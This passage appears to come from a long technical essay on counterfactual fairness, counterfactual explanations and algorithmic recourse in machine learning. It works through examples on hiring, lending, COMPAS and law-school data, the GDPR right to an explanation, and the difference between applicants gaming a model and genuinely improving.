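*Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* lists three main responses to these difficulties. The first is to treat race as a cluster of components and manipulate those, which is close to Kusner and colleagues' view. The second is to follow Kohler-Hausmann and give up on counterfactual methods for studying discrimination. The third is to study only the effect of how a decision-maker perceives someone's race. The article criticizes all three, but according to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), the third is the predominant view in causal inference research, where researchers commonly equate this effect with disparate treatment.

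Researchers usually measure the effect of perceived race with an audit study. They send employers applications that differ only in the name, which suggests the applicant's race, and compare the replies. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) reports that social scientists widely regard such studies as a gold standard for detecting discrimination and are running larger and more complicated ones. Kohler-Hausmann finds the same logic in a 1984 television sketch in which the comedian Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up to find out how New York treats a white man.

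An audit study can show that decision-makers treat the same application differently under a different name. With human recruiters, it measures only the average effect of the name, because a recruiter who has already seen an application can't judge it afresh. With a hiring model, or a language model that reads applications, a developer can run the same application under both names and see whether that applicant's result changes.

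Swapping names cannot detect discrimination that happened before the person applied. Suppose a hiring model awards 5 points for each year of experience and 2 points for a name typical of white applicants, and that discrimination by earlier employers has deprived a Black applicant of one year of work. Swapping the name changes the score by 2 points, but the applicant is 7 points worse off. If the developer deletes the names, swapping them will no longer change the score, but the applicant will still be 5 points behind.

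*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* describes three models trained on real data, the COMPAS records, to predict reoffending without using race. Changing only a defendant's recorded race therefore could not alter any prediction. The researchers then recalculated the features that race might affect, such as the number of previous convictions, as if the defendant's race were different. Of the white defendants whom the models had predicted would not reoffend, between 26.5% and 42.2%, depending on the model, were now predicted to reoffend. These figures depend on the causal graphs used in the recalculation, so they are reliable only if the graphs are accurate.

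It is also unclear what a new name changes. It may suggest a different social class or religion as well as a different race. Kohler-Hausmann adds that signs of race affect how people interpret everything else about a person, in which case the two applications are no longer otherwise identical. A recruiter might assume that a gap in employment was a year of travel if the application has one name, and a year of failing to find work if it has another. This is a good reason not to call the result the effect of race alone, but the result is no less worrying, because reading the same gap differently depending on the name is a clear case of discrimination.

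Someone also has to decide what counts as looking like a member of a race. Kohler-Hausmann describes a case that the US government brought against a North Carolina sheriff for targeting Latino drivers. To find out how often Hispanic drivers broke traffic laws, an expert had two observers sit in parked cars, note violations and judge which drivers looked Hispanic. In 2015 the judge excluded this evidence because the observers had no standard for deciding who looked Hispanic. He noted that other studies had used similar methods, but with Black drivers, as if their race were obvious to any observer.

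### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

Even if we know what it means to change an attribute, we may not be able to find out what the change would do to a particular person. Suppose a bank either approves an applicant (D = 1) or refuses (D = 0). The attribute A is 0 or 1. The background factor U is also 0 or 1, with equal chance, and is unrelated to A. Nobody can observe U. Here are two possible models of the decision:

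- In the coin model, D = U.
- In the mismatch model, D = 1 exactly when A and U differ.

The models give these decisions:

| A | U | D in the coin model | D in the mismatch model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In both models, the bank approves half of the applicants with A = 0 and half of those with A = 1. An experimenter who could assign A at random would find the same thing:

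P(D = 1 | do(A = 0)) = P(D = 1 | do(A = 1)) = 1/2

The only other experiment is to set D, which has no effect on A in either model. So every experiment gives the same results whichever model is true.

An applicant with A = 0 who got a loan must have U = 1 in both models. If her A had been 1, she would still have got the loan in the coin model, but the bank would have refused her in the mismatch model. The same reasoning works for every row of the table, so changing A alters nobody's decision in the coin model and everybody's in the mismatch model.

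Reading the bank's code wouldn't help. Suppose the bank approves everyone who owns a car and refuses everyone else, so that D just records car ownership. Anyone can check that this rule doesn't use A, but we can't check how A affects who owns a car, because we can't observe the same person's life with a different value of A. If the coin model describes car ownership, the rule is counterfactually fair, and if the mismatch model does, the rule is unfair to every applicant.

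Kusner and colleagues accept that assumptions like these are generally impossible to refute, even with experimental data on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same results. They recommend treating the untestable parts of a model as conjectures and revising them if someone measures a previously hidden variable. In the bank example, measuring U would settle the matter. In their survey *Causal Machine Learning*, Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) note that many of the field's assumptions can't be tested with the available data, and that some may be untestable with any data.

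Approving exactly half of each group is the worst case. If the bank approved 90% of applicants whichever value of A they had, changing A from 0 to 1 could make at most 10% of applicants lose a loan and at most 10% gain one, so it could alter no more than 20% of decisions. Experiments alone still wouldn't show whether the true figure was 20% or zero.

The mismatch model also relies on the coincidence that A helps exactly as many people as it harms. Algorithms that infer causal graphs from data usually rule this out by assuming faithfulness, which implies that real effects don't cancel exactly. Given data from the mismatch model, such an algorithm would find no arrow from A to D. But faithfulness only helps to decide which arrows exist, not how much a change in the attribute would alter each person's features. For test scores, that amount depends on the unmeasurable correlation that Silva described.

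### Allowing for a hidden confounder

Since nobody can be sure of having the right model, several researchers have tried to limit the damage from a wrong one. One source of error is a hidden confounder. In the hiring example, beliefs caused 5 points of the 7-point gap in favour of conservatives, and socio-economic status accounted for the other 2. Suppose the employer has no record of status and assumes that beliefs caused the whole gap. It then subtracts 7 points from every conservative's score to make the scores fair.

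If a conservative candidate had been liberal, her original score would have been 5 points lower, but the employer would not have subtracted the 7 points. Her adjusted score would have been 2 points higher, so the correction penalises her for her beliefs.

A sensitivity analysis shows how large this kind of error could be. If the employer thinks hidden factors explain between 0 and 3 points of the 7-point gap, the true effect of beliefs is between 4 and 7 points. Subtracting 7 could then be wrong by as much as 3 points, while subtracting 5.5 would be wrong by at most 1.5.

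Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues developed a general method of this kind in 2019. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* describes the method as keeping the causal graph fixed, varying how strongly the hidden factors correlate, and calculating a bound on the unfairness that could result. Someone still has to decide how strong a correlation to allow for. In the hiring example, the limit of 3 points was the employer's opinion, and no analysis of the recorded scores would confirm it.

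### Being roughly fair under several models

Experts can also disagree about the causal graph. In *When Worlds Collide*, Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017) imagine a university that wants to predict who will graduate on time. Race affects whether a student needs a job, which affects how much they study and therefore whether they graduate on time. Some experts may think that race also affects study in other ways, or that having a job makes graduation less likely even for students who study just as much. A strict meritocrat might insist that the hours a student studies should stay the same in the counterfactual. Each of these views leads to a different model and usually a different fair predictor.

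A predictor usually can't be exactly fair under every proposed causal model. Suppose one expert thinks that being in group 1 lowers everyone's test score by 10 points, and another thinks it lowers everyone's by 6. Someone in group 0 scores 70. Under the first model, they must get the same prediction as a member of group 1 who scores 60, and under the second, the same as one who scores 64. Members of group 1 who score 60 and 64 must therefore get the same prediction. Starting with a group 0 score of 74, the same reasoning applies to group 1 scores of 64 and 68, and so on up the scale. If a higher score must never count against anyone, the predictor has to ignore scores completely. Russell and colleagues observe that as the number of models grows, eventually only constant predictors are fair under all of them.

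They therefore allow a person's prediction to change by a small amount, ε. Suppose the university predicts 0.01 × score for group 0 and 0.01 × (score + 8) for group 1. The person with a score of 70 gets a prediction of 0.70. If they had been in group 1, they would have got 0.68 under the ten-point model and 0.72 under the six-point model, so the predictor is fair to within 0.02 under both. If a model gives only probabilities for what a person's features would have been, the prediction must change by at most ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

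Russell and colleagues train the predictor on its average loss plus a penalty for each causal model under which its predictions change by more than ε. They advise against the simpler approach of finding a fair predictor for each model and averaging the results, because the average could be very unfair to some people under one or even all of the models.

They tested the method on the law-school survey, using the earlier Level 2 and Level 3 models, and on the COMPAS data, using two models that differed in some of their arrows. The fairness condition had to hold for at least 95% of people under both models. On the law-school data, errors grew as ε shrank. On the COMPAS data, the predictors were significantly more accurate than a constant predictor, even with a strict limit on δ. As ε increased, their accuracy approached that of a predictor with no fairness requirement.

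A predictor can be approximately fair under two rival causal models and still be useful. But its fairness is checked only under the models considered, which may share a mistake. Both COMPAS models assume that race does not influence two hidden factors, which Russell and colleagues call juvenile and adult criminality. If that assumption is false, being fair under both models guarantees very little.

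### Searching for plausible graphs

Ten variables can form about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ causal graphs, so experts can't consider them one by one. Binkyte and colleagues suggest using an algorithm to find a graph that fits the data and then asking experts to correct it. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, experts first state only what they are confident about, for example that nothing else in the records affects race, and an algorithm then looks for graphs that fit both the data and these restrictions. The researchers repeat the search on many random resamples of the data and keep every graph it finds. For each graph, they fit a causal model and count the predictions that would change if the protected attribute, such as race, changed.

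They first tried this on 1,000 simulated people with an attribute A and two features. The table shows how many of a simple model's predictions of 0 would have become 1 if A had changed from 0 to 1:

| What the researchers told the algorithm | Average share of predictions changed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.5% | 0% to 60% |
| The features don't affect A | 57.9% | 50% to 66.7% |
| A doesn't directly affect one particular feature | 0.4% | 0% to 6.7% |

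Without any restrictions, the audit is inconclusive. On the same data, adding one plausible restriction produces strong evidence of unfairness, while adding a different restriction produces equally strong evidence of almost none. The intervals measure how much the estimates vary across the graphs that fit a restriction, but they don't include the chance that the restriction is false.

The COMPAS results have the same limitation. The researchers assumed that none of the other variables affect race, age or sex, and that these three don't affect each other. The search produced 352 graphs. For one of the three models, 28.8% of the white defendants predicted not to reoffend would have got the opposite prediction if they had been Black, with a 95% interval from 28.8% to 28.8%. Nobody knows the effect of race on a criminal record that precisely. The interval is so narrow because the method considers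 only uncertainty about the graph. It assumes there are no hidden variables, and the researchers used linear equations throughout.

In 2022, Zuo and colleagues published a method that needs no equations. It starts from a graph in which the direction of some arrows is unknown, and identifies features that the protected attribute cannot affect, whichever way those arrows point. A Level 1 predictor can safely use these features if the known part of the graph is right, but there may be no such features, as in the law-school study.

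## What a counterfactual explanation says about the model and about the world

Counterfactual fairness needs a causal model, which nobody can fully check. Counterfactual explanations, another popular use of counterfactuals in machine learning, don't need one. For example, a bank that rejects an applicant with an income of £30,000 might tell them that it would have offered the loan if they had earned £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) describe these explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They want companies to give one with every automated decision, favourable or not, so that people can understand the decision, contest it, or work out what to change.

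The idea is slightly older than the loan example. Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *From What Ifs to Insights*, trace it to research on software that classified websites as adult content. The explanation for a website was a list of words whose removal would have changed the classification.

### Searching for the nearest different result

Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the model returned score p because certain variables had the values v₁, v₂, …, and that it would have returned score p′ if those variables had instead had the values v₁′, v₂′, … and all the others had stayed the same. Many such statements are usually true of one decision, and the ideal one changes the values as little as possible.

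A computer can find one by running the usual training procedure with the roles reversed. During training, the data stay fixed and the computer adjusts the model. Here the model, f, stays fixed and the computer adjusts one person's features. If x stands for the person's actual features and y′ for the result they wanted, the computer looks for the features x′ that minimise

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

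The first term is large if the model's output is far from y′, and d is the distance between the actual and the altered features. The computer raises λ and repeats the search until the output is close enough to y′. Different random starting points can lead to different counterfactuals, and Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several counterfactuals.

The explanation depends on how distance is measured. Suppose a lender calculates a score as income + 2 × savings, both in thousands of pounds, and approves anyone who scores at least 60. An applicant with an income of £40,000 and savings of £5,000 scores 50. She would have reached 60 with an income of £50,000 or with savings of £10,000. If distance is the amount of money, the nearest change is the extra £5,000 of savings.

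But £5,000 may be a small difference in income and a large one in savings. Wachter and colleagues therefore divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance between people's values and the middle value:

d(x, x′) = |x₁ − x₁′|/MAD₁ + |x₂ − x₂′|/MAD₂ + …

If the MAD is 10 for income and 2 for savings, the change in income has a distance of 1 and the change in savings 2.5, so the explanation now concerns her income. A third option is to add up the squares of the changes in pounds, which favours small changes to many features. The nearest successful applicant would then have an income of 42 and savings of 9. All three explanations are true of the same model and the same applicant. Wachter and colleagues prefer the weighted version because it tends to change only a few features, which makes it easier to follow. It needs some adjustment for yes-or-no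 features, whose MAD is zero unless the two answers are equally common.

The researchers tried several distances on a simplified version of the law-school data. A small neural network predicted students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race, and the researchers searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With plain squared distances, the search gave race, recorded as 0 or 1, values such as 0.3 and −1. After they restricted race to 0 or 1, the search raised one student's earlier grade average from 2.7 to an impossible 8.4. Grade averages cover a much narrower range than exam scores, so even this change counted as small. With the distance weighted by median absolute deviation (MAD), the same student's grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose from 18.3 to 34.9.

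The search for a counterfactual explanation uses no causal model. It treats each feature as if it could change without affecting the others, which is often false. Wachter and colleagues defend this choice partly because one use of explanations is to find mistakes in records. If a clerk typed £30,000 instead of £45,000, correcting the entry changes nothing else in the file. They also doubt that a company could build an accurate causal model relating features such as age, weight and number of pregnancies, let alone explain it to customers.

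### Two claims in one sentence

Suppose the red-car insurer adds a surcharge to any prediction above 0.2. Its model without race predicts 0.8 × (X − 0.5), where X is the redness of the car, so a driver with X = 1 scores 0.4 and pays the surcharge. The insurer can truthfully tell the driver that with X = 0.75 they would have scored exactly 0.2 and avoided it.

The driver could easily conclude that less red cars are safer. But colour doesn't cause accidents in this example, so a respray would leave the driver's risk exactly where it was. Let Y(x) be the accident risk that this driver would have if someone set the redness of the car to x. There are then two claims to consider:

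- f(0.75) < f(1), which is about the model and is true.
- Y(0.75) < Y(1), which is about the driver and is false.

Anyone with access to the model can check the claim about the model by running it twice, but checking the claim about the driver takes causal knowledge that the model doesn't contain.

Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations*, explain why changing a feature often changes a model's prediction without changing the real outcome. The prediction is always an effect of the features, since the model computes it from them. The real outcome may instead be a cause of the features, or share a cause with them. If a model diagnoses an infection from a patient's temperature, cooling the thermometer will lower the predicted risk but won't treat the infection.

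The claims can come apart in the other direction too, and sometimes they agree:

| Change | Does the prediction change? | Does the real outcome change? |
|---|---|---|
| A driver resprays a red car | Yes | No |
| A driver becomes less aggressive but keeps the same car | No | Yes |
| A borrower finds a job, where unemployment causes default and the lender's model uses it | Yes | Yes |

Wachter and colleagues were aware of the distinction between explaining a model and explaining the world. They compare a counterfactual explanation to a statement about someone's beliefs, such as a woman's belief that a man is trustworthy because he is a Capricorn. It may be true that she wouldn't have trusted him if he had been born in another month, even though star signs have nothing to do with honesty.

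Shmueli and colleagues point out that researchers who study cause and effect work in the opposite direction from those who explain predictions. The first group chooses a condition, such as a new advertisement, and estimates what would follow, usually as an average over many people. Explaining a prediction starts with the outcome, such as getting the loan, and involves searching for a condition that would produce it for one person.

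Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed the main methods for generating explanations and criticised them for providing spurious correlations instead of causes and effects. This is a fair warning to anyone who reads the explanations as claims about the world, but it seems mistaken as a criticism of what they reveal about the model. Car colour does cause the surcharge, and an explanation that left colour out because it doesn't cause accidents would hide how the insurer sets its prices.

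### How an explanation can expose a shortcut

An explanation that makes no sense as a claim about the world can be a sign that something is wrong with the model. For example, the pneumonia model predicted a lower risk of death for asthmatics. A doctor who learned that a patient's predicted risk would be higher if she didn't have asthma would have good reason to investigate.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, apply the idea to images. In one experiment, a network learned to tell whether the people in celebrity photographs were smiling. They had added a watermark to every photograph, and in one version of the data it was bold for 98% of the smiling people and faint for 98% of the others.

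A second program then altered photographs of unsmiling people just enough for the network to classify them as smiling. In one example, the program changed the mouth, and the person in the new picture is smiling. In another, it left the face unsmiling and made the watermark bolder. People can see what is wrong with the second picture without knowing anything about neural networks.

Producing a counterfactual picture is harder than changing a few numbers in a table, because a network will often change its output after tiny alterations to many pixels. These alterations, called adversarial perturbations, look like random noise if a person can see them at all. Wachter and colleagues regard them as counterfactuals under another name, but they are useless as explanations because nobody can tell from them which features of the picture the network relied on. The program that Delzer and Bender used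 makes its changes through an image generator, which helps to keep the pictures realistic.

The methods for removing shortcuts from X-ray models needed someone to name the suspected shortcut in advance. With counterfactual explanations, a person only has to recognise a bad reason when an explanation shows it. Delzer and Bender tested a training method based on this, called counterfactual knowledge distillation. A teacher, normally a human expert, looks at each altered photograph and decides whether the person is now smiling. If not, the photograph goes into the training data with the label "not smiling". This adds photographs of unsmiling people with bold watermarks, of which there were only eight among the 800 original training images.

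Delzer and Bender compared this method with four others on five sets of images and found it the most consistently effective. The result is encouraging, but Bender helped develop the method, and in four of the five sets the researchers had created or strengthened the misleading correlation themselves.

The correlation in the fifth set arose naturally, and it shows how much the method depends on the teacher. The network had to classify microscope images of ovarian follicles as dormant or growing. The correct feature to use is the number of cell layers, but growing follicles are also usually larger. If the program made a follicle bigger and the network changed its answer to "growing", most people would think the network was working well.

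Even an expert may not be able to see what a counterfactual explanation has changed in an image. Zech and colleagues found that most regions of an X-ray were enough to identify the hospital. The smallest change that makes a healthy X-ray look to the model like one from Mount Sinai might therefore be a faint difference spread over the whole image that barely alters the metal token.

### How an explanation can hide one

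The search can only change features that the model uses. The red-car insurer's model doesn't have race as an input, so drivers will only receive explanations about the color of their car, even though the surcharge falls more heavily on one racial group.

The problem is worse at the bank that deleted race from its model. Its new formula is base − salary − 0.7 × postcode, so a non-White applicant with a typical postcode for their group pays 0.98 units more than a White applicant with the same salary and a typical postcode for theirs. To get the lower rate, the non-White applicant would have needed either a postcode score 1.4 units higher or a salary 0.98 units higher. If the distance measure treats a unit of each as equally large, the salary change is smaller, so the bank will tell an applicant who asks that their salary was too low. This is true of the model, but the White applicant has the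 same salary, so salary can't explain why the non-White applicant pays more.

Race can be missing from an explanation even when the model uses it. Wachter and colleagues list the explanations for five of the law students. The explanations for both Black students changed their race to White. One of them would have received an average prediction if the student had been White and had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam. None of the three White students' explanations mentioned race, although they came from the same network. Wachter and colleagues conclude that if an explanation changes someone's race, the model's treatment of that person depended on race. An explanation that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race had no effect, because each explanation describes only some of the things that a decision depends on. To find systematic bias, they recommend statistical analysis of many decisions.

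Comparing the reasons for decisions about different people can reveal some of what a single explanation leaves out. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* describes two applicants with nearly identical finances who both get a loan, one mainly because of credit score and income, the other mainly because of employment history and collateral. An audit of approval rates would not detect this difference. The study reports substantial inconsistencies of this kind, on one artificial and three public datasets, in models that passed standard tests of equal outcomes. But such a comparison would not help the red-car drivers, because the insurer's model uses colour the same way for everyone.

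### If her score had been 85

The search for an explanation changes some features and holds all the others fixed. A causal model allows two other readings of "if X had been different", and they can give different answers.

The student in the earlier example studied for 4 hours and scored 75, so her U was 5 in the equation Score = 50 + 5 × Hours + U. What else would have been different if her score had been 85?

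von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, describe the problem as a dilemma. The equations and the background factors together guarantee a score of 75. For the score to be 85, either an equation must fail or the background must have been different.

An interventional counterfactual, the kind that counterfactual fairness relies on, overrides the equation for the variable it changes. Here it sets the score to 85 and leaves her hours at 4 and her U at 5, as if an examiner had typed in the wrong mark. A backtracking counterfactual keeps every equation and changes the background factors instead. For her score to be 85, her hours and U must then satisfy 5 × Hours + U = 35, which many combinations do.

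The choice affects other things too. Suppose that her teacher knows both her hours and her score, and rates her for a reference at Hours + Score/10:

| | Hours | U | Score | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 4 | 5 | 75 | 11.5 |
| Intervention on the score | 4 | 5 | 85 | 12.5 |
| Backtracking, changing only U | 4 | 15 | 85 | 12.5 |
| Backtracking, changing only hours | 6 | 5 | 85 | 14.5 |
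| Backtracking, changing both | 5 | 10 | 85 | 13.5 |

To choose among the backtracking answers, we need to decide which background is closest to the real one. Suppose an hour of study counts as much as 5 points of U, and we measure distance by adding up the squares of the changes. Changing both study time and U then gives a distance of 1 + 1 = 2, while changing only one of them gives 4. The closest alternative is therefore that she studied for 5 hours and had a U of 10. In the general version of the theory, every possible background has a probability, normally higher the closer it is to the real one, so the answer can be a range of possibilities.

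The interventional answer is right for someone who wants to know what a changed mark would lead to, such as a better reference, while backtracking is for someone who wants to know how she could have scored 85. Von Kügelgen and colleagues cite experiments in which people switched between the two: they were more likely to backtrack when asked about the causes of the imagined event, and mostly didn't when asked about its effects.

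Von Kügelgen and colleagues recommend explaining automated decisions with interventions if the person will act on the explanation, and think backtracking may be better if the person wants to understand or contest the decision. The method of Wachter and colleagues uses neither. It can change one feature while holding fixed others that would have changed in response, which is the same mistake as leaving Joe's homework at 1 when his after-school help increased.

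Backtracking also helps explain why the insurer's statement about car colour is easy to misread. If a driver from the group with A = 0 has a car with X = 1, then their aggression is 1, because X = U + A, and so is their accident risk. The claim that this driver would have been safer if their car had been less red is false if we intervene on the colour. It is true if we backtrack and keep the driver's group the same, because a redness of 0.75, for example, would then mean an aggression of 0.75 and a lower risk. The insurer relies on the backtracking reading when it uses colour to predict accidents, whereas a driver who repaints their car blue to be safer relies on the interventional one.

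Backtracking cannot identify which variable causes which. Suppose X and Y always have the same value. X may cause Y, Y may cause X, or a background factor may determine both. Von Kügelgen and colleagues show that all three models give the same backtracking answers, so in each one Y would have been different if X had been different. But setting X from outside would change Y only if X causes Y. This makes backtracking a poor guide to action, but it also lets a developer use it with less knowledge of the world.

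One suggestion is that backtracking might be useful for questions about race and sex, because it doesn't require anyone to imagine an intervention on them. In the case of Nora, the Latina loan applicant, the difficulty would remain, since someone would still have to decide which earlier circumstances would have been different.

Kladny and colleagues turned the theory into a practical method for images and tested it on handwritten digits and photographs of faces. In the digits, thicker strokes tend to be brighter, and thickness causes brightness in their causal model. To show what a digit would have looked like if it had been brighter, the method also makes it thicker, whereas an intervention on brightness would have left the thickness unchanged. If no feature affects any other, the method reduces to the kind of search that Wachter and colleagues proposed. Otherwise it requires a known causal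 graph with no hidden confounders, a condition that is much easier to meet for digits than for loan applicants.

### The right to an explanation in EU law

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, contained no binding right to an explanation of an automated decision. The EU Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, C-203/22) that it does contain one.

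The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally, and argued that trade secrecy protected further details. Yet the score it disclosed to her suggested that her credit was very good.

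In February 2025 the Court held that people in CK's position can require a company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

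The Court also suggested that the Vienna court handling CK's case could find an explanation sufficient if it told her how far "a variation in the personal data taken into account" would have changed the result. This is very close to a counterfactual explanation. But the Court mentions it only as something the Vienna court could accept for this kind of profiling, so companies don't have to use it.

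The result here is the output of the automated system, such as a credit profile. The suggestion therefore concerns the model, and a company could follow it without knowing whether any of the data is causally connected to paying bills. It also covers only the data the company took into account, so the bank that deleted race could comply without mentioning race.

The judgment doesn't specify whether the rest of a person's data should stay fixed when one item varies. The applicant with an income of £40,000 and savings of £5,000 needed an income of £50,000 if her savings stayed the same. If people save an extra £250 for every extra £1,000 they earn, and her savings had risen at that rate, an income of about £46,700 would have been enough. A lender could give either figure, since both describe how a variation in her data would have changed the result. The judgment also doesn't specify which variation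 to report when there are several, so a company could choose the least embarrassing one.

According to the Court, the right is mainly meant to let people give their point of view and contest the decision. If the lender's records have the applicant's income wrong, she needs the £50,000 figure, because correcting one entry won't alter the others. But CK might have wanted to object that her address was no reason to refuse her a phone. She would then need to know whether people's addresses have anything to do with whether they pay, and she could not find that out by varying her own data.

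## Advice on how to obtain a better decision

A rejected borrower usually wants to know what to do next. A counterfactual explanation describes features that the lender's model would have accepted, but not how to acquire them or what else would change in the process. The thesis *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) uses the example of Mario, a homeowner whose bank refuses him a loan for renovations. A counterfactual explanation could show Mario the profile of someone the bank would have approved, whereas recourse is a set of actions he could take to get approved.

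### A raise that also raises savings

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, show how far apart the two can be. In their example, a lender approves anyone for whom

salary + 5 × savings ≥ $225,000

An applicant earns $75,000 and has savings of $25,000, so she scores 200,000. If each feature could change without affecting the other, she would need either a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. The usual search for a counterfactual explanation would return one of these.

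But suppose that people in her position save 30% of their salary:

savings = 0.3 × salary + U

Since 25,000 = 22,500 + U, her U is 2,500. If her salary rises to s, her savings become 0.3s + 2,500 and her score becomes

s + 5 × (0.3s + 2,500) = 2.5s + 12,500

This reaches 225,000 when s is $85,000, which brings her savings to $28,000.

| What she does | Salary | Savings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
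| Nothing | $75,000 | $25,000 | 200,000 |
| Gets a raise of $10,000 | $85,000 | $28,000 | 225,000 |
| Gets a raise of $25,000 | $100,000 | $32,500 | 262,500 |
| Adds $5,000 to her savings | $75,000 | $30,000 | 225,000 |

Telling her to earn $100,000 would work, but that raise is two and a half times as large as she needs. To match the explanation exactly, she would have to earn the extra $25,000 and then spend the $7,500 of it that she would normally save.

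Side effects can also make the advice fail. Suppose the better-paid job is in an expensive city, so her savings fall by $250 for every extra $1,000 she earns. At a salary of $100,000, she would have $18,750 in savings and a score of 193,750, which is lower than before she moved. Karimi and colleagues give a similar example of farmers who move a rice paddy uphill because a model predicts a better yield there. The prediction held the temperature fixed, but the air gets about 1°C colder with every 100 metres of elevation.

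Karimi and colleagues prove that following advice taken straight from an explanation will generally produce the features the explanation describes if and only if the features the person changes don't affect any others. When this condition holds, following the advice guarantees approval. In this example, adding to savings meets the condition, but getting a raise doesn't. Advice that breaks the condition may still succeed, as the $25,000 raise does, but the explanation doesn't guarantee it. A lender could avoid this uncertainty by recommending only changes without side effects, but then it could never advise anyone to look for a better job.

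### Searching over actions

The alternative is to search for the cheapest action instead of the nearest acceptable set of features:

minimise cost(A) subject to f(x_A) = approve

Here A is a set of interventions the person could carry out, and x_A gives the values their features would have afterwards, including side effects. If each equation adds its U to the effect of the causes, x_A is easy to work out. A feature the person acts on takes its new value, and every other feature changes by the same amount as the effect of its causes. After the $10,000 raise, the applicant's savings would be 25,000 + 0.3 × 85,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 28,000.

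Karimi and colleagues measure the size of a change relative to the range of that feature in the population. By this measure, adding $5,000 to savings is about twice as large a change as the $10,000 raise, so the search selects the raise. If the causal model is right, the search never selects a larger change than successful advice based on an explanation would require, because that advice is also among its options.

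An intervention in the strict sense replaces a variable's equation, but many real actions only add to it. Someone who borrows money from their family doesn't usually stop saving out of their salary. A $5,000 raise would increase the applicant's savings to $26,500, and another $2,500 from her family would then be enough. Similarly, a dose of insulin adds to what is in a patient's blood without switching off the body's own regulation. Karimi and colleagues provide a version of the formula for such cases, but someone has to decide for each feature which version applies.

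### What a person can change

No lender should advise an applicant to become younger. Earlier methods therefore let developers mark some features as off limits, but they treated a feature that nobody can change directly as one that can't change at all. Karimi and colleagues separate three types:

- **Immutable** features, such as race, must stay as they are. The advice also can't involve anything that causes them, since changing the cause would change the feature.
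- **Mutable but non-actionable** features, such as a credit score, can change only as a result of something else. A lender can't sensibly say "raise your credit score by 50 points", but it can take into account that paying off a debt would raise it.
- **Actionable** features, such as a bank balance, are ones the person can change directly, sometimes with conditions. Age can only go up, for example, and a person on a temporary visa may be unable to apply for credit.

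One test of the method used part of the German credit dataset, a public set of loan records. It assumed that applicants could not change their sex but could change the loan amount or wait until they were older. The repayment period could change only through the loan amount. One rejected applicant was a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938 over 24 months. The older method's advice amounted to waiting six years. The new method advised him to wait one year and ask for $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. This took 42% less effort by the study's measure, but a loan of $1,138 may not be enough for someone who needs $1,938.

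Across 50 rejected applicants, following the older methods' advice took on average 39% more effort (± 24%) when the lender used logistic regression, and 65% more (± 8%) when it used a decision tree. The new method was bound to do at least as well, because the researchers judged both kinds of advice by the causal model that the new method used. The experiment shows how much effort the new method could save if that model is right, but it doesn't test the model, whose equations the researchers obtained by fitting straight lines to the data.

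The results also depend on how difficult the developer assumes each action to be. *Follow the Herd* (Madaan and Bedathur, 2026) avoids setting these difficulties by hand. It models how past users' circumstances changed over time and treats the most common paths as the easiest. This could mislead someone whose situation is unusual. If most people who raised their income did so by working longer hours, that path will be rated as easy even for a parent who has no childcare. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) lets each person state which features they can't change and which they would rather not change, and searches for advice within those limits.

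### Gaming and improvement

This search does not require the applicant to become more likely to repay. Suppose savings predict repayment only because careful people both save more and repay more reliably. If the applicant borrows $5,000 from her brother and puts it in her account, the lender will approve her, but she is no more careful than before and now has another debt.

*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) calls an action gaming if it changes the prediction without changing the real outcome, and improvement if it changes the outcome too. In its example, a hospital admits visitors without a recent test only if a model predicts that they don't have Covid. An infected visitor with a cough could get in by taking cough drops, which wouldn't treat the infection. Knowing how the features affect one another doesn't prevent gaming, because actions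 are still chosen only to change the prediction.

A model's reliance on spurious correlations affects the advice it can give. Savings and repayment only share a cause here, so changing one does not change the other, as with car colour and accidents. Treating a symptom does not cure the disease either, even though the disease causes the symptom. Advice should therefore depend on whether a feature causes the target, not on whether their correlation is spurious.

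Improvement-focused recourse replaces the condition that the model approves with a condition on the outcome itself. It looks for the cheapest action a for which

P(Y = good after the action | x, do(a)) ≥ γ

where γ is a level of confidence such as 95%. Only causes of Y can change Y, so the advice never involves anything else.

A full structural causal model allows the probability to be based on everything known about the person. If only the causal graph is known and there are no hidden confounders, the probability has to be an average over people who share the features that the action doesn't affect. For example, the hospital could tell a visitor how much vaccination lowers the risk for people in the same postcode, but not for people with the same cough. Vaccination affects symptoms, so people who cough despite being vaccinated differ from those who cough before vaccination.

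The applicant still needs the model to notice the improvement. König and colleagues show that if the model's scores are right on average after people act, the chance of acceptance is at least

(γ − t)/(1 − t)

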